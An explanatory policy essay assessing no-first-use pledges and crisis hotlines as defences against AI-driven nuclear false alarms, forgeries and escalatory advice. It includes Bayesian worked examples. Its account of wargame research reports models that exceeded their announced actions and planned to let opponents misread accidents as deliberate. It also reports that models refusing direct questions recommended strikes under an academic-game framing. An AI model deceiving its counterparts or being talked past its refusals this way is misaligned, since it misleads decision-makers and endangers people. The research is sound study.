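# No-first-use pledges and crisis hotlines as ways to reduce AI-related nuclear risk

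## What is proposed, and the background it needs

A no-first-use pledge is a state's promise never to use nuclear weapons before an adversary does. A crisis hotline is a standing direct channel between the leaders, militaries or foreign ministries of rival states. Both ideas go back to the Cold War, when supporters hoped they would make a crisis or an accident less likely to end in nuclear war. Some people who work on AI risk have since taken them up because AI could produce forged, mistaken or misread signs of an attack that a government might act on.

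The clearest version of the proposal is in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Chaudhry and Klein, 2023), written for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit best known for its 2023 open letter calling for a pause on the largest AI experiments. The paper makes six recommendations to the US government. The third is that the United States formally renounce first strikes, and improve and expand its military hotlines with adversary states so that leaders can communicate quickly in a crisis. Strategists often use "first strike" to mean only an attack intended to destroy the other side's nuclear forces, but Chaudhry and Klein define the renunciation as a categorical statement that the United States "will not initiate a nuclear conflict", which makes it a full no-first-use pledge.

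They expect the pledge to have three effects, any of which could occur without the others. It would ease tension by making American intentions less ambiguous. It would lead to fewer misreadings, in which a rival mistakes something real, such as an exercise or a bomber flight, for the start of a nuclear attack and escalates. It would also "facilitate identification of seemingly inconsistent actions or intelligence that may not be authentic". The first two are familiar arguments for no first use and don't depend on AI, while the third, about identifying fakes, is new.

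Chaudhry and Klein give the whole recommendation two sentences and don't explain their reasoning, but it is presumably similar to the following. If Russian intelligence obtained a recording of an American general ordering preparations for a surprise nuclear attack, analysts would have more reason to check it before anyone acted if the United States had promised never to use nuclear weapons first and had arranged its forces accordingly, because the recording would conflict with much else that Moscow knew. Without the promise, they would have less reason to doubt it.

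On this reading, an American pledge helps Russian or Chinese officers judge evidence about the United States. It does not help American officers judge a warning of Russian missiles; that would require a pledge from Russia. Either pledge is useful only to the extent that the other side believes it.

Chaudhry and Klein worry about fakes largely because, they argue, missiles fly so fast that leaders might have no time to vet a convincing forgery and might default to a nuclear response. The time leaders have depends on how a warning reaches them.

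### From the sensor to the president

Nuclear command and control is the people, sensors, links and procedures through which warnings arrive and launch orders go out. In the American system, which is the best documented, satellites detect the heat of a missile launch and ground radars pick up the missiles later in their flight. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) describes a rule called dual phenomenology, under which an attack assessment draws on two independent sources that work on different physical principles, typically infrared and radar. A fault in one type of sensor should therefore not be enough to establish that an attack is under way.

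*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) sets out the launch decision sequence minute by minute for a Russian missile attack. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, spent much of his career arguing against hair-trigger postures, but his timings agree well with official accounts.

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | A satellite detects the missile's hot plume and sends the data to warning teams |
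| 4 | The teams report no, medium or high confidence that missiles threaten North America |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and call advisers into a conference |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command, which runs US nuclear forces, briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight, and the teams confirm the attack |
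| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–20 | The president chooses an option and proves their identity with a code; the Pentagon sends the launch order |
| 20–27 | Crews authenticate the order, and land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to detonate |

The president has about seven minutes to think. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021) gives a similar figure, less than ten minutes, out of a total flight time of around thirty. Blair's schedule also shows that the radars report while the president is already deliberating, which the two-sensor rule by itself would not suggest. The first briefing may therefore rest on satellites alone.

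According to the Congressional Research Service, a missile from a submarine close to the American coast might arrive in half the time, or roughly fifteen minutes. If officials kept to Blair's timetable, it would land while the president was still deciding. Blair adds that stealthy cruise missiles from submarines would probably escape detection altogether, leaving no warning to assess.

Not every nuclear decision would be this rushed. Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019), in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, studied the problem at the request of Congress for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon. Of the extreme cases in which a president might consider a prompt nuclear strike, they thought the most likely was a regional war in which an adversary had already used a nuclear weapon. In such a war, the pressure would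 build over hours or a few days. A hotline exchange that would be hopeless in seven minutes may be practical over that longer period.

Chambers and colleagues also describe the safeguards against false alarms. Human analysts interpret the sensor data, the two-sensor rule applies, and officers confer to share what they know from other sources. American warning systems displayed a nonexistent Soviet attack in 1979, because of a test scenario, and again in 1980, because of a faulty computer chip. Officers identified these and every other false missile warning before a president had to make a decision.

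When the analysts judge whether a warning is real, they take account of the international situation. A forged video wouldn't show up on radar, but it could make them more likely to mistake a radar glitch for an attack, while a credible pledge or a prompt message from the other capital could make that mistake less likely. Much of the case for the two measures seems to depend on how they affect this judgement, though neither Chambers and colleagues nor Chaudhry and Klein make the connection.

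### Launch on warning

Launch on warning means firing after sensors report incoming missiles but before any has exploded. The temptation to do this comes mostly from missiles in silos, which cannot move and may be destroyed if a president waits. Submarines on patrol are very hard to find, so there is much less reason to hurry to launch their missiles.

Accounts differ on how far the United States relies on this option. Declassified records published by the National Security Archive (2019) show that the war plans came to include launch on warning and launch under attack, and that policy on them developed under the Carter and Reagan administrations. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022), the research site of the analyst Pavel Podvig, describes the American system as one that launches as soon as sensors detect an attack. Chambers and colleagues say that successive administrations have kept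 the option but have had a policy of not relying on it. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the equipment and procedures make a launch on warning possible but official policy does not require one. Nobody can say what a particular president would do with seven minutes left.

Critics want to remove the president's option to launch in haste, because a president without it would have to wait for better information. Chambers and colleagues disagree because they consider a massive American launch against no real threat extremely unlikely, and they think the option helps deter Russia from trying a disarming attack. Their estimate relies on the record of catching past errors. That record is somewhat reassuring, but almost all of it predates AI that could forge evidence or help to interpret it.

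*Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) explains that Soviet planners, by contrast, considered launch on warning, rejected it, and built their forces to absorb an attack and then retaliate. An alarm would pass from the early-warning army through the air defence command to the General Staff, which would call the political leadership into a conference. At most, the leaders would then issue a "preliminary command", which opened the communication links that could carry a launch order. They would normally wait to give the launch order itself until sensors detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

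Since 2020, Russia has reserved the right in its published doctrine to use nuclear weapons if it receives reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way. In 2024 it extended this to a massive launch of other air and space weapons. Podvig suspects that the wording may be meant partly to keep an attacker guessing, and that the underlying procedures have not changed much. Outsiders, presumably including the US government, cannot be sure of this.

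### The false alarm of 1983

The best-known case of an officer rejecting a warning took place on 26 September 1983, at the command centre for the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. The computer reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more within minutes, and raised the alert from a launch to a missile attack. The crew checked the equipment and the software and found nothing wrong. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, still told his superiors that the alarm was false.

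Petrov had some direct evidence, since the visual picture from the satellites did not confirm a launch. But much of his reasoning, as Podvig reconstructs it, was about what a real attack would look like. Although relations were very tense that autumn, he thought a surprise American attack unlikely, and he did not expect one to consist of a few missiles. He also knew that the satellite system, in formal service for only nine months, was prone to false alarms. According to Physics Today, he later gave the small number of missiles as his main reason. An investigation found that the software had misprocessed the satellite's signal in difficult lighting. The usual explanation is that sunlight reflected off clouds.

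The alarm appears to have gone up the chain of command automatically, followed by Petrov's assessment. This account, from Podvig, is more cautious and better supported than the popular one, in which one man prevented a nuclear war by keeping the alarm to himself. Other command posts would probably have recognised the error too. If they had all missed it, the likely result was a preliminary command, with no launch unless warheads exploded. The Soviet decision to wait for explosions contributed at least as much to safety that night as Petrov's judgement did.

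The episode is somewhat encouraging for the Future of Life Institute's proposal. Petrov compared a signal with his picture of the adversary and found that they did not match, which is roughly what Chaudhry and Klein hope a pledge would help officers do. But he managed it without any American pledge. He was also uncertain, and thirty years later, in an interview for the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he put the odds at fifty-fifty. His main test would have failed against a different error. If the computer had shown several hundred missiles, the false alarm would have looked like the attack he expected.

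### The pledge and the hotline

A no-first-use pledge is a form of declaratory policy, which is what a state says publicly about when it would use nuclear weapons. The usual alternative is calculated ambiguity, where a state deliberately leaves this open. Some nuclear-armed states have pledged no first use, but the United States never had when the Congressional Research Service updated its primer in 2021. A pledge does not by itself change a state's missiles or sensors. It also does not rule out launch on warning, because a government that fires on a warning believes it is responding to an attack. If the warning is false, that government has used nuclear weapons first while believing it kept its pledge. A pledge therefore gives a state little direct protection against its own false alarms unless the state also changes its forces and plans. Most of the pledge's potential benefit comes from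 how other states interpret the behaviour of the state that made it.

A hotline lets one side ask the other a question, or volunteer an explanation, without going through ambassadors or the press. The link between Moscow and Washington is the most famous, but lines also run between defence ministries and between military commands. Whoever receives a message has to judge whether it is authentic (really from the other government) and sincere (true and honestly meant). Better technology can help with authenticity but cannot do much about sincerity, since a government planning a surprise attack would also use the line to deny it. An exchange also takes time. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a roundtable held that year and funded by the Future of Life Institute, where participants worried that AI would speed up nuclear decisions.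 One panellist argued that the slowness of diplomacy and other human channels can itself help to calm a crisis. That seems right for a crisis lasting days, but it is much less clear for a president who has seven minutes to decide and must spend some of them waiting for an answer.

Assessing each measure therefore means asking what it can do about an error caused by AI, whether that is a forged recording, a false alarm or a misreading of something real. It also means asking what conditions the measure needs to work, including how the pledge is worded, what forces stand behind it, what equipment the hotline uses and how much time is available.

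## How AI could produce a false or misread alarm

Even if people keep control of the decision to launch nuclear weapons, AI could give them bad information or bad advice. Public discussion tends to focus on a machine making the decision itself, but seven of the nine nuclear-armed governments have committed in some form, at least on paper, to leaving it to people, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026).

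| Route | Who makes the mistake | What leads them to it | When it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged material | Leaders, their staff, journalists and the public | Fake video, audio, images or documents, often on phones and social media | Mostly over the hours or days of a crisis |
| Faulty analysis or warning | Analysts and warning crews, then the leaders they brief | Software that misreads real data, or that processes data an adversary has planted | From routine intelligence work to the first minutes after a sensor alarm |
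| Escalatory advice | Planners, advisers and leaders | A model that compares possible responses and favours a forceful one | When officials draw up and weigh their options |

The routes can combine, as when a forged document enters the data that software analyses. But they differ in who must be convinced and how long the error takes to develop, so a remedy for one may not help with another.

### Forged material

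Herbert Lin, a security scholar at Stanford University, describes this route in *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation* (2026), an essay for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. He sets out three hypothetical crises: one over Taiwan, one between the United States and North Korea, and one in Europe that begins with a NATO exercise. He argues that large language models matter in such crises because they can produce enormous volumes of false material and require little expertise, so many more people can try to create it.

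Lin worries more about the accumulation of fakes than about any single convincing one. Analysts must treat each plausible lead as potentially meaningful, and checking it takes time and attention they may not have. Lin also claims that synthetic content often influences early assessments and crisis briefings more than traditional intelligence does. This is the boldest claim in the argument and the one that most needs evidence, since governments have secret sources that a forger cannot easily reach.

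Suppose Russian analysts are watching real bombers take part in the NATO exercise (the details here are not Lin's). The same morning, they find a leaked order, several accounts from people living near the airbase, and a satellite image of warheads leaving storage, all forged. Each would be weak evidence alone, but together they would look like independent confirmation, even though one person with one model could have produced them all. Because the bombers are real, the false interpretation of them is harder to dismiss.

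In *Disinformation as a multiplier of existential threat*, Drollette (2026) introduces Lin's essay by conceding that the scenarios may seem implausible, but argues that recent history shows otherwise. He cites October 2022, when, according to the analyst Polina Sinovets, Vladimir Putin used deepfakes and other disinformation to spread a false story that Ukraine was about to set off a "dirty bomb", a device that scatters radioactive material. Sinovets thinks Putin wanted to justify a possible Russian nuclear strike in advance, and so intimidate Ukraine and its allies while 20,000 to 30,000 Russian troops withdrew from part of Kherson. The case suggests that a government will deliberately spread a false nuclear story, but it is much weaker evidence that another government would believe one and act on it.

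*How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (Dumbacher, 2025), a Foreign Affairs article, describes more specifically how a forgery could reach an American president. When the warning system detects a threat, officials try to verify it with satellite data, recent statements by foreign leaders, social media and foreign news. Officers, civil servants and political appointees then decide what to pass up the chain and how to present it. A forgery could get in at that point. It could also reach the president directly, because presidents now carry phones, and Dumbacher notes that Donald Trump sometimes reposts deepfakes. American law does not require a president to consult anyone before ordering a nuclear strike.

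Dumbacher's examples are mostly misreadings of real events. After watching a fake video, an American leader might mistake a Russian missile test for the start of an offensive, or a Chinese live-fire exercise for an attack on an ally. This seems more plausible than a fake video causing a launch by itself, because it would be easy to doubt a report of incoming ballistic missiles that infrared and radar sensors had not detected. The exception is a reported attack with weapons that sensors would probably miss, such as the stealthy cruise missiles that worried Blair, because the lack of a sensor warning would not prove the report false.

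The nearest thing to a real test came in May 2025, when nuclear-armed India and Pakistan fought for several days. One widely shared video appeared to show Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, the Pakistani military's chief spokesman, admitting the loss of two fighter jets. The voice was AI-generated and did not match the lip movements (Chatterjee, 2025, *Video Of Pakistan Admitting To Losing Two Fighter Jets Is A Deepfake*). X users had shared the video nearly 700,000 times by 9 May, according to Bellingcat's *India-Pakistan Conflict* (2025). The News Minute's *Deepfakes, voice clones and AI images amplified disinformation on India-Pak conflict* describes how it reached prime-time television debates. Alt News' *News outlets first publish then delete reports based on fake video* reports that two Indian newspapers, the Statesman and the Free Press Journal, ran stories based on it and then took them down.

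Other fakes were less successful. Indian fact-checkers quickly exposed a video in which Trump seemed to threaten to "destroy Pakistan", and Bellingcat judged its impact minimal. A later video, viewed more than 344,000 times on Facebook, appeared to show Trump accusing India of breaking the ceasefire with a drone attack on civilians. Full Fact's *Video of Donald Trump talking about India and Pakistan is a deepfake* (2025) traced it to an altered clip from 2020.

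The forgeries fooled editors, broadcasters and a large audience. It is unknown whether they influenced either government. The fact-checkers traced videos and did not study military decisions, so the lack of any reported effect on those decisions is only weak evidence that there was none. People may also check a fake that could set off a nuclear alarm more carefully, because it would have to be very bad news, whereas Chaudhry's supposed confession was good news for the Indians who shared it.

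The false claim most like a missile warning did not need AI. According to *Fake pilots, fake missiles, fake news* (2025), from the Indian outlet Newslaundry, Pakistan's state news agency reported that India had launched six ballistic missiles and that five had landed in the Indian city of Amritsar. The real Chaudhry repeated the claim that Indian missiles had hit Indian territory on national television, and Indian authorities rejected it. *How social media lies fuelled a rush to war* adds that Pakistani ministers amplified false claims of military success, some of which relied on recycled footage. AI made an existing problem worse. Some of the people spreading false reports were the officials a rival would have to ask for the truth.

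### Faulty analysis and warning

Software can make a mistake before anyone has looked at the evidence, whereas a forgery has to persuade a person. In Blair's timetable, American warning teams have about three minutes after receiving the first satellite data to report how confident they are that missiles threaten North America. If they relied on a program that mistook something harmless for a missile plume, they might report high confidence and so bring in the president.

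Dumbacher describes this as hallucination, a word people normally use when a language model invents facts. In software that reads sensor data, the equivalent is a false positive. She thinks it would be hard to prevent because there is so little data to train the software on. Nobody has carried out a nuclear attack since 1945, so engineers would have to use missile tests, space-tracking data and synthetic examples. Such software might pass every test and still fail in conditions that nobody thought to simulate. The much older software behind the Soviet false alarm of 1983 failed in a similar way.

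An adversary could also supply the false data. Lin's list of possible forgeries includes manipulated satellite data and synthetic intelligence feeds. The motive is unclear, since a state that convinced its rival that missiles were on the way would invite a nuclear strike on itself. A third party that hoped to profit from a war, or a state that wanted its rival to stop trusting its own sensors, might have more reason to try.

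The American two-sensor rule offers some protection against both problems. It would offer less if a single program combined the infrared and radar data before anyone saw them, because an error in that program would affect both sets of data. Dumbacher warns against using AI to merge data sources for speed, though for the more general reason that it removes human checks.

American military planners use the phrase "left of launch" for efforts to predict an enemy's missile launch and disrupt it in advance. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* argues, from contracts, government documents and commanders' statements, that AI is increasingly part of this work. With no missile in flight and no sensor alarm, a program might mistake unusual truck movements and radio traffic for signs that a rival was about to launch, and officials might then consider striking first. This kind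 of software error seems the most likely to lead to a deliberate first strike, but it also leaves the most time to find the mistake.

Errors of this kind do harm only if somebody believes them. Dumbacher cites research in which people with average familiarity with AI tended to defer to its outputs instead of checking for bias or false positives, even on national security matters. Checking a conclusion is even harder when the software cannot show how it got there. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* argues that the danger is false confidence in the information that shapes leaders' understanding of a crisis, and that the agreement to keep humans in charge of launches tends to obscure this problem. On a Lawfare podcast, the journalist Joshua Keating asked what having a human in the loop means if all of that human's information comes from AI.

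The finding about average users may not carry over to warning crews, who train for the job and have seen false alarms before. Petrov doubted his computer partly because he knew how often it was wrong. That suggests an awkward possibility, which is that better software could make over-trust worse. A crew that had seen ten years of correct readings would have less reason to question the one that was false. (How much any warning should count also depends on how likely an attack was beforehand, which needs working out separately.)

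Dumbacher proposes keeping AI out of early warning and nuclear command, except for uses such as cybersecurity and backup power. She would also consider giving intelligence officers a set period to validate the information before a president acts on it. The United States can put accuracy ahead of speed because it could still retaliate after absorbing an attack. A state with fewer or more exposed weapons might not accept the delay.

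### Advice that favours escalation

AI could also make war more likely without any false evidence. Officials might give a model an accurate description of a crisis, ask it to compare possible responses, and receive advice that favours force.

In the most discussed experiment on this, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in a crisis (*AI Arms and Influence*, 2026). Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

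On every turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. At the nuclear levels, the simulation also had a 5 to 15% chance of causing an accident by replacing the chosen action with a more violent one. Only the side that had the accident knew the action was unintended.

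In 95% of the games, at least one side reached the level that Payne counts as tactical nuclear use. That figure may be slightly too high because it includes every option above that level, and two of those are threats rather than strikes. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. In two cases, an accident escalated a lesser choice by GPT-5.2. In the third, Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, in a scenario where the prompt included a warning that the side that hesitated faced "total annihilation".

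The models' stated intentions matched their actions about 70% of the time, with rates of 75% for GPT-5.2, 72% for Claude and 50% for Gemini. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time at the lowest levels, but as the stakes rose it often went further than it had announced, doing so in 70% of cases in the middle range and 60% at the highest levels. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one, and opponents that had come to expect restraint were unprepared.

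In one scenario that resembles a false alarm, the prompt included a high-confidence report that the opponent was in the final stages of preparing a massive nuclear strike. Gemini went to all-out war by the fourth turn, after its opponent had issued three final warnings in a row. In a different game, Claude opened by returning its forces to their pre-crisis positions. It wrote that the intelligence had significant gaps and that acting on it could start the war it was trying to prevent. The two models faced different opponents, so this is not a clean comparison, but the choice of model may matter a great deal when the evidence is doubtful.

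Payne's games are much weaker evidence of how a real government would behave. The scoring rewarded escalation, since the side that took the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the gap in force, and territory decided who won. A concession was therefore close to a losing move, so it is less surprising that no model made one. The games also included no human decision-makers, and Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions. Newer versions have since replaced all three models. The games do show that a model that looks restrained in one setting can behave very differently in another, so anyone buying such a system has good reason to test it under time pressure.

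Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, ran a larger test. They gave eight models multiple-choice questions about what a real state should do, including 76 escalation scenarios, and asked each question five times. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its escalation answers. Threats of nuclear use were more common, at 8 to 22% depending on the model.

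These results conflict with Payne's less than they seem to. Payne counted games in which a model reached a certain level at any point over many turns, under rules that favoured escalation, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. More worryingly, the models in the larger study answered inconsistently. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, so two officials who asked the same question might get different advice. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the option of a strategic nuclear strike raised the share of nuclear answers by 4 to 8 percentage points for three of the eight models.

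The framing and language of a question can also affect a model's answer. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) found that several models refused to answer a direct question about nuclear use, but all nine engaged when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. A model might therefore refuse an official who asks outright but give a wargamer a recommendation. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary of the result, some of the models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

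The danger depends heavily on whether officials would take the advice, which none of these experiments measured. The Irregular Warfare Center suggests a less direct influence. If a pre-emptive strike comes out best in six of ten simulations, the planners who ran them may carry that number into their assessment of a real threat. This is a plausible argument rather than a finding. There is some evidence that models differ from the people they would advise. In an earlier US–China wargame without nuclear options, cited by Payne and by Jensen and colleagues, models were more aggressive than national-security experts.

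### The case that the danger is overstated

Several sceptics focus on the possibility of AI launching nuclear weapons by itself. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to delegate a launch to AI, now or later. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* similarly holds that AI's main effect will be on how people think about escalation and risk. Both are probably right about delegation, but a human makes the final decision in all of the routes described here. The AI Frontiers article also warns that AI is making humans more likely to start a nuclear war, partly through miscalculation.

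A more serious objection is that critics count the errors AI could add but ignore the ones it could remove. A speaker in Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026) points out that algorithms process information faster than people, which could make them very good at early warning and so make deterrence more stable, but calls this by far the minority view. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, also thinks AI in early warning could help prevent escalation if governments understand the risks better.

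If software cut three minutes from the time between detecting a launch and briefing the president, the president could have ten minutes to think instead of seven, provided the military did not use the time saved to launch sooner. Better software might also have recognised the reflections that fooled the Soviet system in 1983. On this view, Dumbacher's ban would be a mistake if the systems it preserved made more errors than the ones it kept out. Outsiders would find this hard to judge because governments are unlikely to publish the error rates.

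*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, another Texas National Security Review article, suggests that awareness of AI's risks may also make leaders more cautious about where they rely on algorithms. It describes the evidence on how militaries will bring AI into their nuclear systems as "nascent" at best. Lin's scenarios are among the more alarming, but he does not oppose the technology. His earlier article for the same journal, *A Commonsense Approach to Understanding Costs and Benefits*, identifies uses for AI in maintenance and operational planning and proposes principles for applying it responsibly.

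Sceptics are most convincing when they argue that one fake video or software fault would not lead to a launch, because too many people and sensors would have to fail together. Their case is weaker for slower errors. Forged material and poor analysis could persuade officials over several days that a rival is preparing to attack, and those officials may then be too ready to believe a false warning from a faulty sensor.

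### Where a pledge or a hotline could help

A no-first-use pledge gives analysts a reason to doubt a forgery only if the forgery shows something the pledge rules out, as the forged order in the NATO illustration would. It would give them no reason to doubt the May 2025 fakes described above, because those concerned lost jets, threats and ceasefire violations, all of which can happen without a state using nuclear weapons first. A hotline helps with more kinds of forgery, since one government can ask another about any suspicious recording, and a crisis based on forgeries usually leaves hours or days to ask. But the officials who answer may have repeated false claims themselves, and a forger might also fake the call.

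How much a no-first-use pledge or a hotline can help when software makes an error depends largely on when the error occurs. If the software falsely reports a launch, neither measure can change the sensor readings, and a president with seven minutes has little time for a conversation. Both measures are more likely to help if the software wrongly predicts an attack before any launch. Such predictions are largely judgements about intent, so a credible pledge is directly relevant, and officials would probably have time to ask the other side what its forces were doing. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation wants nuclear powers to strengthen crisis channels with a focus on AI for much the same reason, to prevent a mistake from growing into a catastrophe.

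No-first-use pledges do seem to enter the reasoning of decision-support models. In a small follow-up check by Jensen and colleagues, 25% of the answers about what China should do mentioned its no-first-use policy. It is unclear whether this made the advice milder. In the main study, models recommended nuclear threats or use least often for the United States, which has made no such pledge, followed by Israel and India. The rate for China was just below that for the United Kingdom. A government that had pledged no first use could get a more dependable effect by telling its planners to leave first use out of the options the software compares, although the software might still recommend a conventional attack that provoked a nuclear reply.

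A hotline could let a government explain an action that went further than intended, including one by an AI agent acting without orders, though it cannot improve a model's advice. Payne's games show why the other side might not believe the explanation. The models could have used their public statements to tell the opponent about an accident, but in some of the reasoning Payne quotes, they planned to let the opponent think it was deliberate because looking reckless might be an advantage.

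## Working out whether a warning is genuine

Chaudhry and Klein claim that a pledge would help officials spot false intelligence. A pledge can do this only by changing how likely an attack seemed before the warning arrived, since it contains no information about any particular recording or radar track. That change can still matter a great deal, because nuclear attacks are so rare that even a very reliable warning may leave a leader unsure whether it is genuine.

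### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability when new evidence arrives. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is not. A probability of 1 in 1,000 is the same as odds of 1 to 999. The rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if an attack is under way than if it is not. The CIA's *Bayes Theorem for Analysis* describes analysts who judged only this ratio for each new item of evidence, while a computer updated the odds. Evidence with a ratio far from 1 is "diagnostic". Troop movements that are as common before exercises as before wars have a ratio of about 1, so they should not change the odds.

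The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates of real risk. Suppose that in one tense week there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a rival is about to attack. A warning appears with probability 0.99 if an attack is coming and 0.001 if not. The likelihood ratio is 0.99 divided by 0.001, or 990, so a warning raises the odds of an attack from 1:999 to 990:999, a probability of about 50%.

If a warning system detects 99% of attacks and gives a false warning in 0.1% of weeks without one, about half of its warnings would be real when an attack occurs in one week out of 1,000. Over a million weeks, there would be 1,000 attacks, and 990 of them would set off a warning. There would also be 999,000 weeks without an attack, and 999 of those would produce a false warning.

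Suppose the rival has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and the leader believes the promise enough to lower the starting probability of an attack to 1 in 10,000. The same warning then implies only about a 9% chance of attack.

The claim holds up in this example, but the tenfold reduction is an assumption, and nobody has measured how much a real pledge changes a rival's estimate. The pledge also makes the leader more sceptical of every warning, including a true one, without making the leader better at telling real warnings from false ones. A pledge could also help the leader tell them apart if the country making it arranged its forces so that a real attack would need days of visible preparation, because a warning without those preparations would then be suspicious.

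Real warning systems have used a crude version of this reasoning. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes Bruce Blair's account of how NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command that assesses missile warnings, reached its conclusions. NORAD gave roughly equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence about a rival's broader intentions. Positive signs of an attack from any two were enough for high confidence. In a severe crisis the strategic intelligence might already be positive, so a false alarm from one type of sensor could have been enough. NORAD was even prepared to count an unexplained sensor failure as a sign of attack.

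The clearest way a pledge or a hotline could affect a missile warning is probably by keeping the strategic intelligence from turning positive, though a batch of forgeries might turn it positive. Barrett and colleagues assume that the procedures have changed little since about 1975, but outsiders cannot check this.

The real inputs to the calculation are very uncertain. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* warns that the evidence for such probabilities may be so thin that the figures are "fuzzy". Even the false-alarm rate depends on what counts as an alarm. According to Barrett and colleagues, American crews held between 43 and 255 conferences a year from 1977 to 1983 to check a possible missile, but no more than two a year went on to a formal threat assessment.

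### How forgeries change the calculation

Suppose that AI-generated recordings, images and documents raise the probability of a false warning from 0.001 to 0.01. The likelihood ratio falls from 990 to 99, and a warning then implies about a 9% chance of attack without the pledge and about 1% with it. More forgeries give a leader less reason to worry about any one warning, because warnings are weaker evidence of an attack when false ones are more common.

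This only helps a leader who knows about the forgeries. A leader who did not know would still put the chance that a warning was genuine at 50% when it was really 9%, and would face about ten times as many false warnings. A pledge is most useful in this situation, provided the leader believes it. The leader would then put the chance at 9% when it was really 1%, which is still too high but much less alarming. The best version of Chaudhry and Klein's argument may therefore be that a pledge gives some protection against forgeries that nobody has noticed.

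Leaders may well not know how far to trust their sources. In *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context*, Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues (2023) describe a tabletop exercise, part of a project sponsored by the US State Department, in which players advised the leaders of fictional countries. The players trusted human sources more than AI ones. Some pointed out that decision-makers have learned how much to doubt human sources but have no comparable sense for algorithms. Another worry was that policymakers might distrust a system when it was right and trust it when it was wrong.

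The example also assumes a constant false-alarm rate, but a forger could choose when to trigger a false alarm. The Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* describes the danger of a third party trying to set two nuclear powers against each other. Such a party would release the fakes during a crisis, when the starting probability was already high.

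*Out of the Loop Again* (2025) suggests that AI could instead make early warning more accurate. If it cut the false-warning probability to 0.0001, false warnings would be a tenth as common, but a warning would imply a 91% chance of attack without the pledge and 50% with it. This would be an improvement overall, but leaders would find it much harder to resist acting on the rare false warning, even if they believed the pledge.

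### What a hotline message is worth

A reply over a hotline is another piece of evidence, so the same rule applies. Suppose the leader who faces the 50% warning calls the rival, who denies that an attack is under way. Nearly all innocent governments would deny it, but so would most attackers. If 99% of innocent governments and 90% of attackers would deny it, the likelihood ratio is about 0.91, and the denial lowers the chance of attack only from 50% to about 48%.

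The economist Thomas Schelling observed in *The strategy of conflict* (1980, first published in 1960) that a player's manoeuvres, like speech, can deceive, but have "an evidential quality that mere speech has not". A useful message would therefore offer something that an innocent government could easily provide and an attacker could not. The rival might order its bombers to land where satellites could see them, or let foreign officers into a missile base. An attacker who did either would probably lose surprise or weaken the attack.

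Suppose that 80% of innocent governments but only 10% of attackers could supply such evidence. The likelihood ratio is then one-eighth, so receiving the evidence lowers the chance of attack from 50% to 11%, or to 1.2% if the leader also believes the pledge.

Failure to supply what was asked for would also be evidence of an attack. By the same figures, 20% of innocent governments and 90% of attackers would fail, so a failure would raise the chance of an attack from 50% to 82%. Asking is therefore risky, because an innocent government might be too slow or disorganised to help. A leader who put the chance at 20% before the call would then put it at 53%.

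| What the leader has to go on | Chance of attack without a pledge | Chance of attack with a believed pledge |
|---|---|---|
| The warning alone | 50% | 9% |
| The warning, knowing that forgeries have made false warnings ten times as common | 9% | 1% |
| The original warning and a bare denial | 47% | 8% |
| The original warning and good evidence of innocence | 11% | 1.2% |
| The original warning and a failure to supply that evidence | 82% | 31% |

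These figures assume that the reply really comes from the other government and that it arrives in time. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) models an analyst who must repeatedly choose between raising the alarm and waiting for more signals. Waiting can produce better information but may leave too little time to respond. In Barrett and colleagues' model, Russian leaders facing an apparent attack from submarines have at most one minute to decide, and most likely none, so exchanging evidence could not help them. It might help if the warning came from intelligence about an attack still in preparation.

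### When a leader would strike

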